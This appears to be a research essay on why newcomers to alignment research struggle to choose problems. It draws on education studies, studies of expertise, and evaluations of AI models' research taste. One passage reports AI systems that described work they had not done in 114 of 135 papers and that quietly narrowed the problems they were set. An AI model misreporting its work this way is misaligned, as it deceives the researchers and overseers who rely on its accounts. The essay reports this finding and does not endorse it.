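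Borrowed assumptions also can't explain a complete lack of results. Harwood and Cifuentes each proved something new by removing an assumption from someone else's theorem while keeping most of its framework. At most, borrowed assumptions explain why people who do produce results rarely start an agenda unlike their mentors'.

Newcomers could list ten research questions before studying an author closely and ten more afterwards, and judges could compare the lists without knowing which came first. If newcomers absorb the author's assumptions, their later questions should be better informed but more alike, and fewer should challenge the author's starting point. A lack of practice, time or talent might make the questions poor, but wouldn't make them grow more alike.

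### Did the programmes end too soon?

At Dovetail, people needed roughly six full-time weeks to see how the concepts related to the research problems. That leaves a full-time fellow on a ten-week programme with four weeks. Someone working half-time for ten weeks puts in about 200 hours. Members of the first cohort had each worked more than that, on average, when Altair reported that they had only just got up to speed.

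Programmes of this length are still normal. MATS (2026) advertised a ten-week autumn fellowship, and Pivotal (2026) offered a nine-week fellowship in London, with up to six more months for strong projects. Harwood's work also fits this explanation, since anyone assessing him at the end of 2024 would have seen that he explained ideas well but would not have seen any of his later results.

Time alone did not help rmoehn, who spent four years trying, though with only nine months of funding and several changes of subject. Cifuentes needed only a few months. Programmes extend the strongest projects, so many fellows who received extensions would probably have done well without them. Comparing them with fellows who didn't receive extensions is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether extra time helps.

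A lottery would be a fairer test of whether newcomers stall because they lack time or because they lack practice in choosing problems. If a programme had more fellows worth extending than it could fund, it could draw names, let the winners carry on as before, and check two years later who in each group had started a research direction. If the fellows had lacked time, the winners should be well ahead. If they had lacked practice in choosing problems, more months spent on explainers or assigned projects should make little difference.

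### Would they have stalled on any route?

Some people may be unsuited to starting research directions, however they prepare. In a comment on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, a former researcher wished they had given up on AI safety earlier and was happier in a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning. Bailey reached a similar view about studying the inner workings of models, and was later glad that the partner had left. Bailey expected that winning a place together would have meant spending two miserable months failing to keep up.

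Bailey's case also shows a problem with this explanation. Bailey was lost in one kind of research but found and tested a promising idea in another within two days. The second project needed less mathematics and gave an answer almost immediately, so Bailey may have been in the wrong subject or may have needed quicker feedback. Anyone who gives up can conclude that they lacked the ability, and nobody can prove them wrong because they have stopped trying. Though rmoehn felt better suited to software than to theory, they were sceptical of the idea that people are built for one kind of work.

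Dovetail may already have the data to test whether its programme teaches people to start research directions or selects those who already can, instead of judging this in hindsight. In its later rounds, it paid shortlisted applicants £200 to spend six to ten hours writing a project proposal before they had any of its training. If fellows wrote a second proposal on a new topic at the end, outside researchers could score both without knowing which was which. If the second proposals were no better than the first, and the first scores predicted who went on to start a research direction, the programme would mostly be selecting people who could already do it. If the proposals improved a lot and the fellows' ranking changed, at least part of the ability would have come from what they did between the two proposals.

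## What do studies of students and scientists show?

Alignment programmes have trained too few people for anyone to tell why some stall. Universities have trained many more researchers, and a few studies have measured how their skills develop. Nobody seems to have judged the research questions that beginners propose after writing explainers, but one study of graduate students who teach comes fairly close.

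### Does teaching improve research skills?

*Graduate Students' Teaching Experiences Improve Their Methodological Research Skills* (Feldon, 2011) compared 95 students in the first three years of science and engineering degrees at three American universities. Forty-six only did research, while the other 49 also taught undergraduates or worked with middle-school teachers. Each student wrote a research proposal in early autumn, revised it during the year, and submitted it again in late spring. At least two raters scored each version on ten skills.

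The students who taught improved more on two of the ten skills, framing testable hypotheses and designing experiments. The paper's text gives their advantage as 0.40 standard deviations for hypotheses and 0.48 for experiments, but the figure captions give 0.58 and 0.63. For hypotheses, after adjusting for how the students started, a randomly chosen student who taught would outscore a randomly chosen one from the other group about 61% of the time on the lower estimate and 66% on the higher one.

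Students were not randomly assigned to teach. Feldon's team adjusted for research experience, two tests of scientific reasoning and the autumn scores, but the students who taught may have been more motivated or had more supportive departments. Testing ten skills also makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance. A strict correction requires a p-value below 0.005, which the result for experimental design meets (0.002) and the result for hypotheses narrowly misses (0.006).

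A testable hypothesis is a kind of conjecture, so this is some evidence that helping other people understand science can improve a skill that distillers need. It is much weaker evidence about problem selection, because the students spent the year revising proposals they had already written, and the raters judged whether a hypothesis was testable without considering whether it was worth testing.

Feldon's explanation is that teachers who guide students through investigations practise on many different problems. Suppose a student wants to know whether warm water is good for yeast. The teacher has to help make that a prediction that could prove wrong, then work out what to measure and what to hold constant. The next student asks about something else. A research assistant usually works on a few similar projects, and someone else often chose the questions in a grant proposal before the assistant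 arrived.

The type of teaching made no detectable difference. That fits the explanation, since graduate students who teach middle-school science are unlikely to learn much about their own subject but still have to plan investigations. The groups were small, though, so a real difference could have gone undetected.

Writing an explainer provides less of this practice, because the original author has already turned a vague question into a precise claim. But teachers and distillers both have to put their reasoning into words, and Feldon expected this to help too. The study can't separate the two effects, and if most of the benefit came from planning investigations, distillers would miss most of it.

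The proposals also provide evidence on whether good distillers and good researchers have similar skills. Three of the scores covered setting the work in context, using the literature and framing hypotheses, and the first two are close to what a distiller does. Correlations among the three ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, so one score accounts for 19% to 41% of the variation in another. That is less overlap than the forum commenter who called the skills very similar would expect, but more than Altair saw among Dovetail's fellows. The true overlap may be smaller, because the same raters read the same document for all three scores, and good writing may have raised all of them.

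### Good students who can't find a question

Professors have long noticed that some excellent students struggle when their courses end. For *The Transition to Independent Research*, Lovitts (2008) held 14 discussion groups with 55 professors in seven subjects at two American universities. On average, they had been professors for 25 years and had supervised 15 dissertations.

The professors said that the students who found research difficult were often very bright, with top grades in college and graduate school. Economists at both universities described people who learned the material easily but couldn't come up with an idea for a dissertation, or couldn't tell an interesting question from a dull one. One economist described the reverse, a student who had done only fairly well in his course but suggested to him that a concept from it might solve a puzzle in international economics. The economist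 hadn't known the puzzle existed, and specialists in international economics knew little about the concept. The student was not very good at learning formulas but had understood the ideas behind them.

Hallgren hoped distillers would make this kind of connection by applying one agenda's ideas to another problem. The student made one without being assigned to, though they understood the technical material less well than some classmates who never had such an idea.

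An engineer in another group offered a reason why coursework is poor preparation. Students know that a set problem has an answer and that finding it can't take too long, or the teacher wouldn't have set it. In research, most attempts fail and the student has to decide what else to try. Explaining a published theorem is closer to coursework, because somebody has already found the answer. In a survey that Lovitts cites, 35% of third-year doctoral students, and 42% of those in the physical sciences, didn't think their courses had given them a good foundation for independent research.

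The professors disagreed about whether such students can change. Some thought that certain people's minds are not suited to producing knowledge. But an engineer described students who were close to dropping out and became fairly good researchers after a few months of almost daily contact with an adviser or colleague. A historian refused to assign topics after seeing a colleague's students write boring papers on assigned ones. Fellowships that supply the problems may run the same risk, although fellows have only weeks to find a topic, rather than the years a doctoral student has.

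These accounts are less reliable than the number of professors suggests. The professors already knew how each student had turned out, so they may have remembered the successful ones as more original than they had seemed at the time. Lovitts also sorted the professors' remarks using a theory that treats analytical and creative intelligence as separate, so her analysis can't show that they are.

Admissions could produce the same impression. Suppose a department accepts applicants who have either excellent grades or unusually original ideas. Everyone admitted with ordinary grades will have original ideas, but some of those with excellent grades won't. Within the department, students with better grades will therefore tend to be less original, even if grades and originality are unrelated or go together among all applicants. A fellowship that accepts some people for their writing and others for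 their research would create the same pattern, which could partly explain what Altair saw.

### The people around a student

*Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development* (Feldon, Litson and colleagues, 2019) reports on 336 doctoral students in biology at 53 American universities. Each year for four years, the researchers asked the students for a piece of research writing they had produced alone, and raters scored it on twelve skills, including framing hypotheses.

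About 35% of the students improved steadily, and 13% got worse before improving. The other half stayed level or declined slightly. Years of laboratory work evidently don't guarantee progress, at least in the skills that show up in writing.

The best predictor of steady improvement was whether postdocs, researchers who have recently finished their doctorates, took an active part in laboratory discussions. Students in laboratories where they did had 4.2 times the odds of improving steadily. If 20% of students elsewhere improved steadily, about 51% would do so in laboratories with active postdocs, though the plausible range is wide, from about 28% to 74%. Having postdocs in the laboratory made no significant difference by itself, and neither did any of the study's measures of the supervisor's involvement.

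Feldon and colleagues also asked who in each laboratory helped to choose specific questions and form hypotheses. Neither activity significantly predicted improvement. Taking part in those decisions could still help students. The students were reporting what other members of the laboratory did, and the outcome combined twelve skills, so an effect on hypotheses alone could have disappeared in the total.

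There are other reasons for caution. The analysis tested 78 possible predictors, although it corrected for the number of tests. By the fourth year, up to 57% of the writing scores were missing. Laboratories where postdocs talk a lot may be better in other ways, or attract students who would have improved anyway.

Students in this study who scored well on one skill tended to score well on all twelve. The analysis found high, medium and low groups, but no distinct group that handled the literature well and framed hypotheses badly. This seems to conflict with the professors' stories, possibly because raters scored hypotheses the students had already written down, often on a topic that came from their laboratory. A student who can't find a topic would look much like the others once given one.

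### What does explaining improve?

Experiments on explanation are much better controlled than studies of doctoral training. In a 1994 experiment, Michelene Chi and colleagues had eighth-grade students read a passage about the human circulatory system. Students who explained each line to themselves as they read learned more than those who read the passage twice.

*Inducing Self-Explanation* (Bisra, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 69 comparisons between learners who were prompted to explain and learners who weren't. The average benefit was 0.55 standard deviations, which would put a typical prompted learner ahead of about 71% of those who weren't prompted.

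Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) reports that some prompts worked better than others. Prompts to conceptualise the material had an average effect of 0.87, compared with 0.43 for prompts to justify something for another person. Explaining for an audience may therefore be no better for the learner than explaining in private, though the studies also differed in other ways. The benefit was larger for people studying a text (0.79) than for people solving problems (0.48), which is encouraging for distillers, who spend most of their time on texts.

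The largest effect, 1.37, came from prompts that asked learners to anticipate what came next, but this is weak evidence because only one comparison used such prompts. More comparisons would be useful, because guessing the next step of an argument before reading it is much closer to conjecture than explaining a step already on the page.

The benefits of self-explanation may also fade. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found small to moderate gains on immediate tests, including on problems that required people to adapt a procedure. It found much less evidence that the gains lasted or that the method worked reliably in classrooms.

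Logan Fiorella and Richard Mayer tested something closer to writing an explainer. In experiments published in 2013, students read a lesson on the Doppler effect, and some of them taught it by recording a short video lecture. A week later, those who had taught it understood it better than those who had only studied it. Preparing to teach without actually teaching had little lasting benefit. Teaching helped these students even though, like distillers, they were explaining to an audience that couldn't ask them questions.

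All these experiments measured comprehension, or transfer to new problems that the researchers had written. None measured whether people came up with better questions of their own. Even when researchers taught students to ask questions, they usually tested how well the students understood what they read, according to a 1996 review by Barak Rosenshine, Carla Meister and Saul Chapman.

### Does explaining show people what they don't know?

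Explaining might lead to questions if it exposes gaps, even though it doesn't teach people to choose between those questions. There is good evidence that it exposes something. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and can openers. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, participants then wrote a step-by-step account of how some of the devices work, answered a question that required real understanding, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. People overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

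Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and they have found it in experts as well as novices. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) describes a study in which physics and music experts understood texts in their own fields better than other readers did, but judged their understanding less accurately because they were overconfident. So Gillen and Harwood's confidence in every step of a false proof was not unusual.

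But people can't tell from a fall in confidence alone where the gap is. Meyers (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining one thing also shows people that they overrated their understanding of unrelated things. Someone who fails to explain a zipper may become less sure that they understand a can opener, without having learned anything about can openers. Explaining seems to make people somewhat humbler in general, in addition to anything specific they discover. A distiller who feels less certain of a theorem still has to find out which step is responsible, and whether the problem is in their understanding, the text or the field.

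The devices in these experiments also have known mechanisms, so an expert could fill every gap that participants found in their own knowledge. The experiments therefore support the claim that explaining helps people judge their own ignorance more accurately, but they can't show how often it uncovers something nobody knows.

### Art students who looked for a problem

Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied problem finding in work published as *The Creative Vision* in 1976. They asked 31 art students to each choose some of 27 objects on a table, arrange them and draw a still life. Nobody told the students what the drawing should be about. The researchers watched how many objects each student handled, how closely they examined them and how unusual their choices were.

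Critics then judged the drawings without knowing how the students had worked. They rated the drawings by students who had explored more before starting as more original, but not reliably better in craftsmanship. About seven years later, these students also tended to be more successful as artists, though the relationship was modest.

An art teacher who looked only at craftsmanship would have missed the originality that set the exploratory students apart. Someone who judges newcomers to alignment research by how clearly they explain existing ideas could make the same mistake.

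Still, 31 students are too few for firm conclusions, and nobody tried to teach them to explore. The students who handled more objects may have been more curious or confident to begin with, so the study gives no reason to think that telling less exploratory students to handle more objects would make their pictures more original. It does suggest that what people do before settling on a problem is worth watching.

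### When knowledge gets in the way

Knowing a subject can also make some solutions harder to see. Wiley (1997), in *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, gave 24 students puzzles in which they had to find a word that goes with three others. One set was "plate", "broken" and "shot", and the answer was "glass". Baseball fans tend to think of "home", which fits "home plate" and "broken home" but doesn't go with "shot".

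Students who knew a lot about baseball and students who knew little both solved half of the puzzles unrelated to the game. Each student also saw five misleading puzzles. On those, students who knew little about baseball gave correct answers 40% of the time (24 of 60 answers), compared with only 15% (9 of 60) for students who knew a lot.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, doubted that this was good evidence about experts, because knowing about baseball doesn't make anyone an expert at word puzzles, especially puzzles designed to mislead baseball fans. They tested chess players on chess instead, using positions with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. The familiar solution often stopped even experts from seeing the better one, and reduced their performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. But it affected stronger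 players less.

Very little experience can cause the problem. Bilalić and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which people measured out water with jugs. After five problems that all had the same long solution, 64% of participants failed a problem that needed a shorter solution. Only 5% of people who hadn't done the first five problems failed it.

These results suggest that newcomers could be more at risk than their mentors. Someone who has explained five papers by the same author has seen the same methods succeed five times, like the people in the jug experiment, but lacks the range of alternatives that seems to protect the best chess players. This is a guess, since nobody has tested it on researchers.

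The experiments also exaggerate how much familiar methods hinder people, because psychologists choose problems where those methods fail or work badly. In research, the familiar method may be the right one. Harwood extended the good regulator theorem by following the structure of the proof he had explained, and a newcomer who deliberately avoided that structure might have proved nothing.

Telling people to ignore what they know doesn't seem to help much. Wiley and Jolly (2003), in *When two heads are better than one expert*, report that in earlier work warnings had failed to free knowledgeable people from the baseball answers, and a break had helped only novices. They then tested seven pairs who both knew baseball, seven who both knew little about it, and seven mixed pairs. The mixed pairs solved about eight of ten misleading puzzles, while the other two groups solved about six. Within the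 mixed pairs, the two partners contributed roughly equal numbers of correct answers.

The researchers' conclusion that mixed pairs did better than their members would have done alone rests on a weak comparison. They took the expected scores from earlier experiments, in which individuals had 30 seconds to think after seeing the third word, while the pairs had up to two minutes. The pairs solved nearly all the neutral puzzles, of which individuals had solved half. Two people working independently at that rate would between them have solved only about 75% (1 − 0.5²), so the extra time probably helped everyone. It is fairer to compare the pairs with each other, but the mixed pairs' lead over the knowledgeable pairs could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

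### How much of this applies to alignment?

The experiments on comprehension probably transfer best to alignment research, because reading a hard text and explaining it is much the same activity whether the subject is the circulatory system or a theorem about agents. A newcomer who explains a theorem can expect to understand it better than one who reads it twice, although most of the learners in these experiments were students working on material far easier than a research paper.

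The teaching study applies more to experimental alignment than to conceptual research, because its raters rewarded hypotheses that an experiment could test. In conceptual work, a good conjecture may instead be a precise statement that somebody could prove or refute, like the one Gillen and Harwood proposed about simple latents. The students also had most of an academic year, while many fellowships last about ten weeks.

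The biology results raise a concern about working alone, because an independent distiller has no one in the role of an active postdoc. An adjunct distiller, who works with a team, may get more of the help that the biology students had. If the results also hold in small fellowships such as Dovetail's, having former fellows join the discussions might help more than extra hours with the mentor. However, people in a biology laboratory share a workplace and equipment, and theorists who meet online for an hour a week may not get the same benefit.

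The professors describe the same problem that alignment mentors report, but a doctoral student in economics has an advantage over a newcomer to alignment because the economists all seemed to recognise a good question when a student brought them one. Yudkowsky and Christiano have both thought about alignment for many years and still disagree about which difficulties are central. A newcomer who learns to choose questions that one of them admires may not impress the other, and it could take years to find out whose judgement was better.

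## Do AI models that explain research well also choose good problems?

Studies of students can't easily separate the effect of knowledge from the effects of talent and supervision. AI language models offer another comparison because they are trained on most of the published literature and can explain nearly any of it. How well they choose problems therefore shows roughly how much knowledge and fluent explanation help by themselves.

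AI models have an impressive command of the research literature. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a test for which physicists wrote 50 unpublished research problems, most of which would take a world-class expert nearly a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. Models did about as well without internet access, which suggests that they had already learned the formulas they needed. But people had chosen the problems, which called for known methods.

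AI models are an imperfect guide to whether explaining research helps people choose good problems. Companies train models heavily on tasks with answers that can be graded, and a model usually starts each session with no memory of how its earlier choices turned out. A human distiller can think about one question for a year, argue about it with colleagues and watch a favourite idea fail. If models choose problems badly, that suggests wide reading and fluent explanation aren't enough to choose well, but writing explainers might still help a person do so.

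### Can models recognise a good proposal?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the most direct test in alignment. It tests whether models can tell which safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have motivated these proposals. Baig and colleagues then discarded the weaker questions, added some of their own, and ended up with 45.

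The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Automated grading, with some human review, cut these to three per question, or 135 in total. One filter favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones. Baig and colleagues thought this improved quality but reduced novelty.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. At first they hardly agreed. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals, a researcher from the other pair had the same preference only 53% of the time. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% on the judgements that researchers felt very confident about. Averaging the two partners' earlier scores didn't increase agreement, so the improvement seems to have come from hearing each other's reasons.

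For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and let no proposal appear more than ten times. This left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and none of the other 18 models clearly did better than chance.

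The models released after Fable 5 did no better. Claude Opus 5, the most recent one tested, was among those that scored within the range of chance.

Part of the gap comes from models judging proposals by how well they answer the motivating question, even though the instructions said to judge the proposals themselves. In the 18 pairs where both proposals came from the same question, the models' explanations suggest that this drove 42% of their choices. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, but its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter of the same-question pairs right.

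Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. The novelty ratings correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but had little to do with the models' own preferences. The models mostly preferred the proposals they rated as more important, but their importance ratings correlated only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). They could apparently recognise novelty, which the researchers valued, but gave it little weight when choosing between proposals.

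### Does agreeing with experts show good taste?

Baig and colleagues did not carry out the proposals, so their test can't show whether the preferred ones would have led to better research. Agreement between researchers can't show this on its own either. If two researchers each pick the better proposal 87% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, they will agree about 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). Two researchers who follow the same fashions could agree just as often while picking the better proposal no more often than chance. The group was also small, and one researcher gave 38 of the 92 answers.

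Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the comparison was unfair because the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models hadn't. A co-author replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader worked out that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models couldn't search the web, so neither had much chance to consider the proposals carefully.

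When researchers disagreed, the most common reason was that they expected different experimental results (23% of cases). In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. Running the experiment could settle disagreements about results, and rereading the proposal could settle those caused by misreading, but it isn't clear what would settle disagreements about weighting.

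Another way to measure taste is to see which papers other researchers later use. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) ranked papers by how quickly they gathered citations and tested whether models could predict the ranking. This method doesn't require a panel of experts, but papers can also gather citations because their topic is fashionable.

TASTE therefore shows that models don't reproduce the considered judgement of one group of researchers. It is weaker evidence that the models' judgement is bad. The result still matters for newcomers, because mentors and funders also have to judge proposals before anyone knows how the research will turn out.

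Tests in other sciences have also found that models are better at explaining than at judging. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes 99 problems based on published drug research. Each gives the model the evidence available at some point in a project whose later results are already known. GPT-6 Astra earned 83.3% of the available credit. It was best at reconstructing molecules and explaining experimental evidence, and weaker at choosing compounds and predicting their measured properties.

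Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 after teams used it for demanding scientific tasks. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes the company as finding the model highly capable of supporting literature review but poorly calibrated about novelty and about which technical details matter. For example, it overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

### How far do models' ideas go beyond their sources?

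Researchers have to come up with ideas as well as judge proposals. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, collected 219,655 ideas from AI systems in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. Each system started from five related papers and was told to propose something novel. Tang and Yang compared these ideas with later papers by people who had cited at least one of the five.

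To measure how much an idea differed from its sources, the researchers converted texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the subjects are similar. On a scale where zero means no difference, the distance from the average of the starting papers was 0.322 for the AI ideas and 0.410 for the human papers. About 90% of the AI ideas used a method that wasn't in the starting papers, but only 10.5% had a new research question.

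The AI ideas look like the work of a writer who knows five papers well and can vary their methods but not their questions. The comparison favours the human papers, though, because a human paper may cite one of the five in passing and be about something else, while every AI idea had to build on all five. Plenty of human research also applies new methods to old questions. Four of the five models were fairly small, but GPT-5.4, the only leading commercial model, stayed even closer to its sources than the small ones did, at 0.289.

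The scores also depended heavily on how people set up the system. Models that answered in a single step, without searching for more papers, stayed closest to their sources (0.265). A system in which several AI agents discussed proposals, and were told to make each one very different from what came before, reached 0.382, not far below the human papers. So some of the apparent lack of originality depends on how people ask for ideas. An irrelevant idea would also score well, though, so a high score doesn't mean an idea is good.

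In December 2025, Baig and colleagues tested the quality of AI-written proposals in a small blind trial. They had a model write 40 proposals, picked the best two, and entered them in a real selection round against proposals from professional researchers. Nobody noticed that an AI system had written them. One came last and the other ranked 37th out of 74. Two proposals are too few to establish much, but the 37th-place result suggests that a model can sometimes write a respectable proposal if people choose which one to submit.

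In *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?*, Roytburg and Shi (2026) tried a narrower task. They showed models the main finding of each of four recent alignment papers and hid the other findings. The models could propose up to 64 follow-up experiments per paper, and another model checked whether any of these matched the 36 hidden findings. A proposal counted as a match if it described the right experiment, even if it predicted the wrong result.

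GPT-5.5 did best, recovering about 21 of the 36 hidden findings on average. Fable 5 recovered about 16, fewer than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recovered 19. The choice of paper mattered more than the choice of model. Between them, the models recovered all eight hidden findings in one paper but only two of seven in another. Five of the seven in that second paper concerned a technique for limiting what a model learns from bad training examples, and the models rarely connected it to the main finding. Telling them about one of the five didn't make them much better at guessing the others.

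A commenter on *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?* pointed out an error in how Roytburg and Shi tested whether models remembered the papers. The commenter and the researchers agreed that memory probably hadn't affected the main results, but the commenter also worried that there were too few papers and that better prompting might have produced better answers. A model's proposed experiment may also be as good as the paper's, even if it is different. So the study shows that experienced researchers sometimes make connections that models miss, but not that the models' plans were poor.

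### Where models beat experts

Models do much better when a computer can score their ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known faults to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to requests designed to get round safety training. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing the results.

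Each fault had several benchmarks, standard tests with a numerical score. The agents' score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap to a perfect result that they closed on each benchmark, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. Methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities didn't count. The best methods reduced all ten faults and worked on larger models and on a test the agents had never seen.

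Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience in technical AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults. The researchers submitted 30 ideas after up to eight hours' work each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of about six hours of searching.

However, the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault. Even if the agents' ideas were no better on average than the humans', the best idea for a fault would come from the agents about 97% of the time, because they had 150 methods against about four human ideas. They would win on all seven faults more than 80% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether an individual AI idea is better than an individual human one, as Chen and colleagues partly acknowledged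 by declining to treat it as a direct comparison.

In a second experiment, which is harder to explain away, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, so an experienced person's choice of starting point made no measurable difference once the agents could easily test ideas.

In October, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reported a fairer comparison of how well models and human experts design experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model or an expert decided what to test and what the results meant. When a model decided, a separate AI agent wrote the code, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing power, though the estimated advantage of 2.3 times could plausibly be anywhere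 from 1.15 to 4.37. Sherburn counts picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but the test didn't measure this, because it fixed the problems in advance.

AI systems have also solved famous open problems in mathematics. Baig and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2026 announcement that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in physics. People had already stated these problems and decided they mattered, as with the machine-checked proof about natural latents.

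### Originality or feedback?

The idea that models understand research but aren't original doesn't explain all of these results. In the mathematics, settling a long-standing conjecture took more than restating existing work. In alignment, when Chen and colleagues made agents discard any method that another model rated as too familiar, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. A model gave those scores, so they are only a rough guide, but the agents evidently could move away from familiar methods when rewarded for it.

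A better explanation is that models do well when they get clear feedback, and without it they can fail to recognize their own best ideas. Suppose there are 128 ideas and one is clearly the best. An agent with a reliable benchmark can test them all and keep the winner. Otherwise, someone has to compare the ideas by reading them, perhaps in a knockout tournament with seven rounds. A judge who is right about each pair 77% of the time will pick the best idea in about 16% of tournaments (0.77⁷). If the judge is right only 60% of the time, that falls to about 3%.

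But in the successes, people supplied the problem as well as the feedback. Cases where people supplied a problem but the models had no simple score to improve can help separate the two. Inc. Russia reported on one such test at Carnegie Mellon University, where nine AI systems each wrote one paper on each of 15 open problems in physics, chemistry and materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the requirements, and 114 failed a check for scientific integrity, usually because the system described work it hadn't done. In 21 cases the system had narrowed the problem without saying so. Another AI model did the checking, and scientists agreed with its judgements of quality only about two-thirds of the time.

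In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found similar weaknesses in six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. In both tests, giving the models the problem was evidently not enough, which supports the feedback explanation.

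The drug problems show that feedback has to arrive in time to be useful. Whether a compound works is a matter of fact, but the model had to choose before seeing the result, and it did worse at this than at explaining the evidence it already had. Newcomers also have to choose a first project before they can see how it turns out.

Feedback also can't show whether the problem was worth solving. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* warns that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour. An agent could get a perfect score for reducing deception on every benchmark without anyone learning whether those benchmarks measure the kind of deception that matters. Chen and colleagues had to make that judgement themselves, with no score to check it against.

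This agrees with Nanda's view that people learn to choose projects slowly because they see so few outcomes. It also suggests that newcomers who can explain a field but can't choose a problem in it don't necessarily lack originality. Even the experienced researchers in TASTE barely agreed with each other until they had talked. Employers who expect connectors to become more valuable are assuming that this kind of judgement will stay scarce, which is plausible as long as nobody finds a quick way to score it. Sherburn was able to score judgement in the design of experiments, where the leading models' advantage in computing efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

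## How can a newcomer practise choosing problems and forming conjectures?

It can take months to find out whether a long research project was worth doing, so most of the exercises that researchers recommend give newcomers quicker, rougher feedback on many more ideas. Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial of any of these exercises. The evidence for them is mostly testimony from people who used one and went on to do good research.

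### Ranking questions with a mentor

Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* begins with the simplest method. The newcomer writes a list of research ideas, a mentor scores each from 1 to 10, and the two discuss any they still disagree about after some reflection. Neel Nanda recommends much the same in his 2025 advice to people who want to study the inner workings of AI models. He suggests spending at least an hour on the list, aiming for twenty ideas or more, and scoring them before looking at the mentor's scores. Seeing the mentor's scores first may keep newcomers from learning what they would have chosen on their own.

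A distiller can take the list of open questions from an explainer they have just finished writing. Suppose the explainer covers why an unsure AI system should ask before acting, and lists six open questions. The distiller ranks them from 1 (most worth working on) to 6, and the mentor ranks them without seeing the distiller's answers.

| Open question | Writer's rank | Mentor's rank | Difference squared |
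|---|---|---|---|
| How much error by the user can the system tolerate? | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| What if the wording of the request affects the user's mistakes? | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Would training produce a system that is unsure in the right way? | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| What if the good and bad outcomes differ in size? | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| What if two users disagree? | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| What if answering takes up the user's time? | 6 | 5 | 1 |

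The squared differences add up to 12, so Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, is 1 − 6 × 12/(6 × 35) ≈ 0.66. Two unrelated rankings of six items have a correlation at least this high about 9% of the time, so the writer would have to repeat the exercise with new questions, perhaps monthly, to see whether agreement is improving.

Discussing the disagreements is more useful than the score. The mentor might point out that one line of algebra is enough to work out what happens when the outcomes differ in size, and that a fixed rate of user error is almost as easy to analyse. The writer apparently favoured questions they could see how to start. They can watch for that habit next time.

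### Testing one question for two weeks

The writer now picks the question about wording, which the mentor ranked first, and writes down what they expect to find. Before committing to a project longer than a month, Preetum Nakkiran, a researcher quoted in *Research Taste Exercises*, writes a few pages on why the question is interesting, why the answer would be valuable and what he expects it to be. Half a page is enough for two weeks of work. Suppose the writer predicts that a system with the user's interests at heart will choose whichever wording catches the most bad actions.

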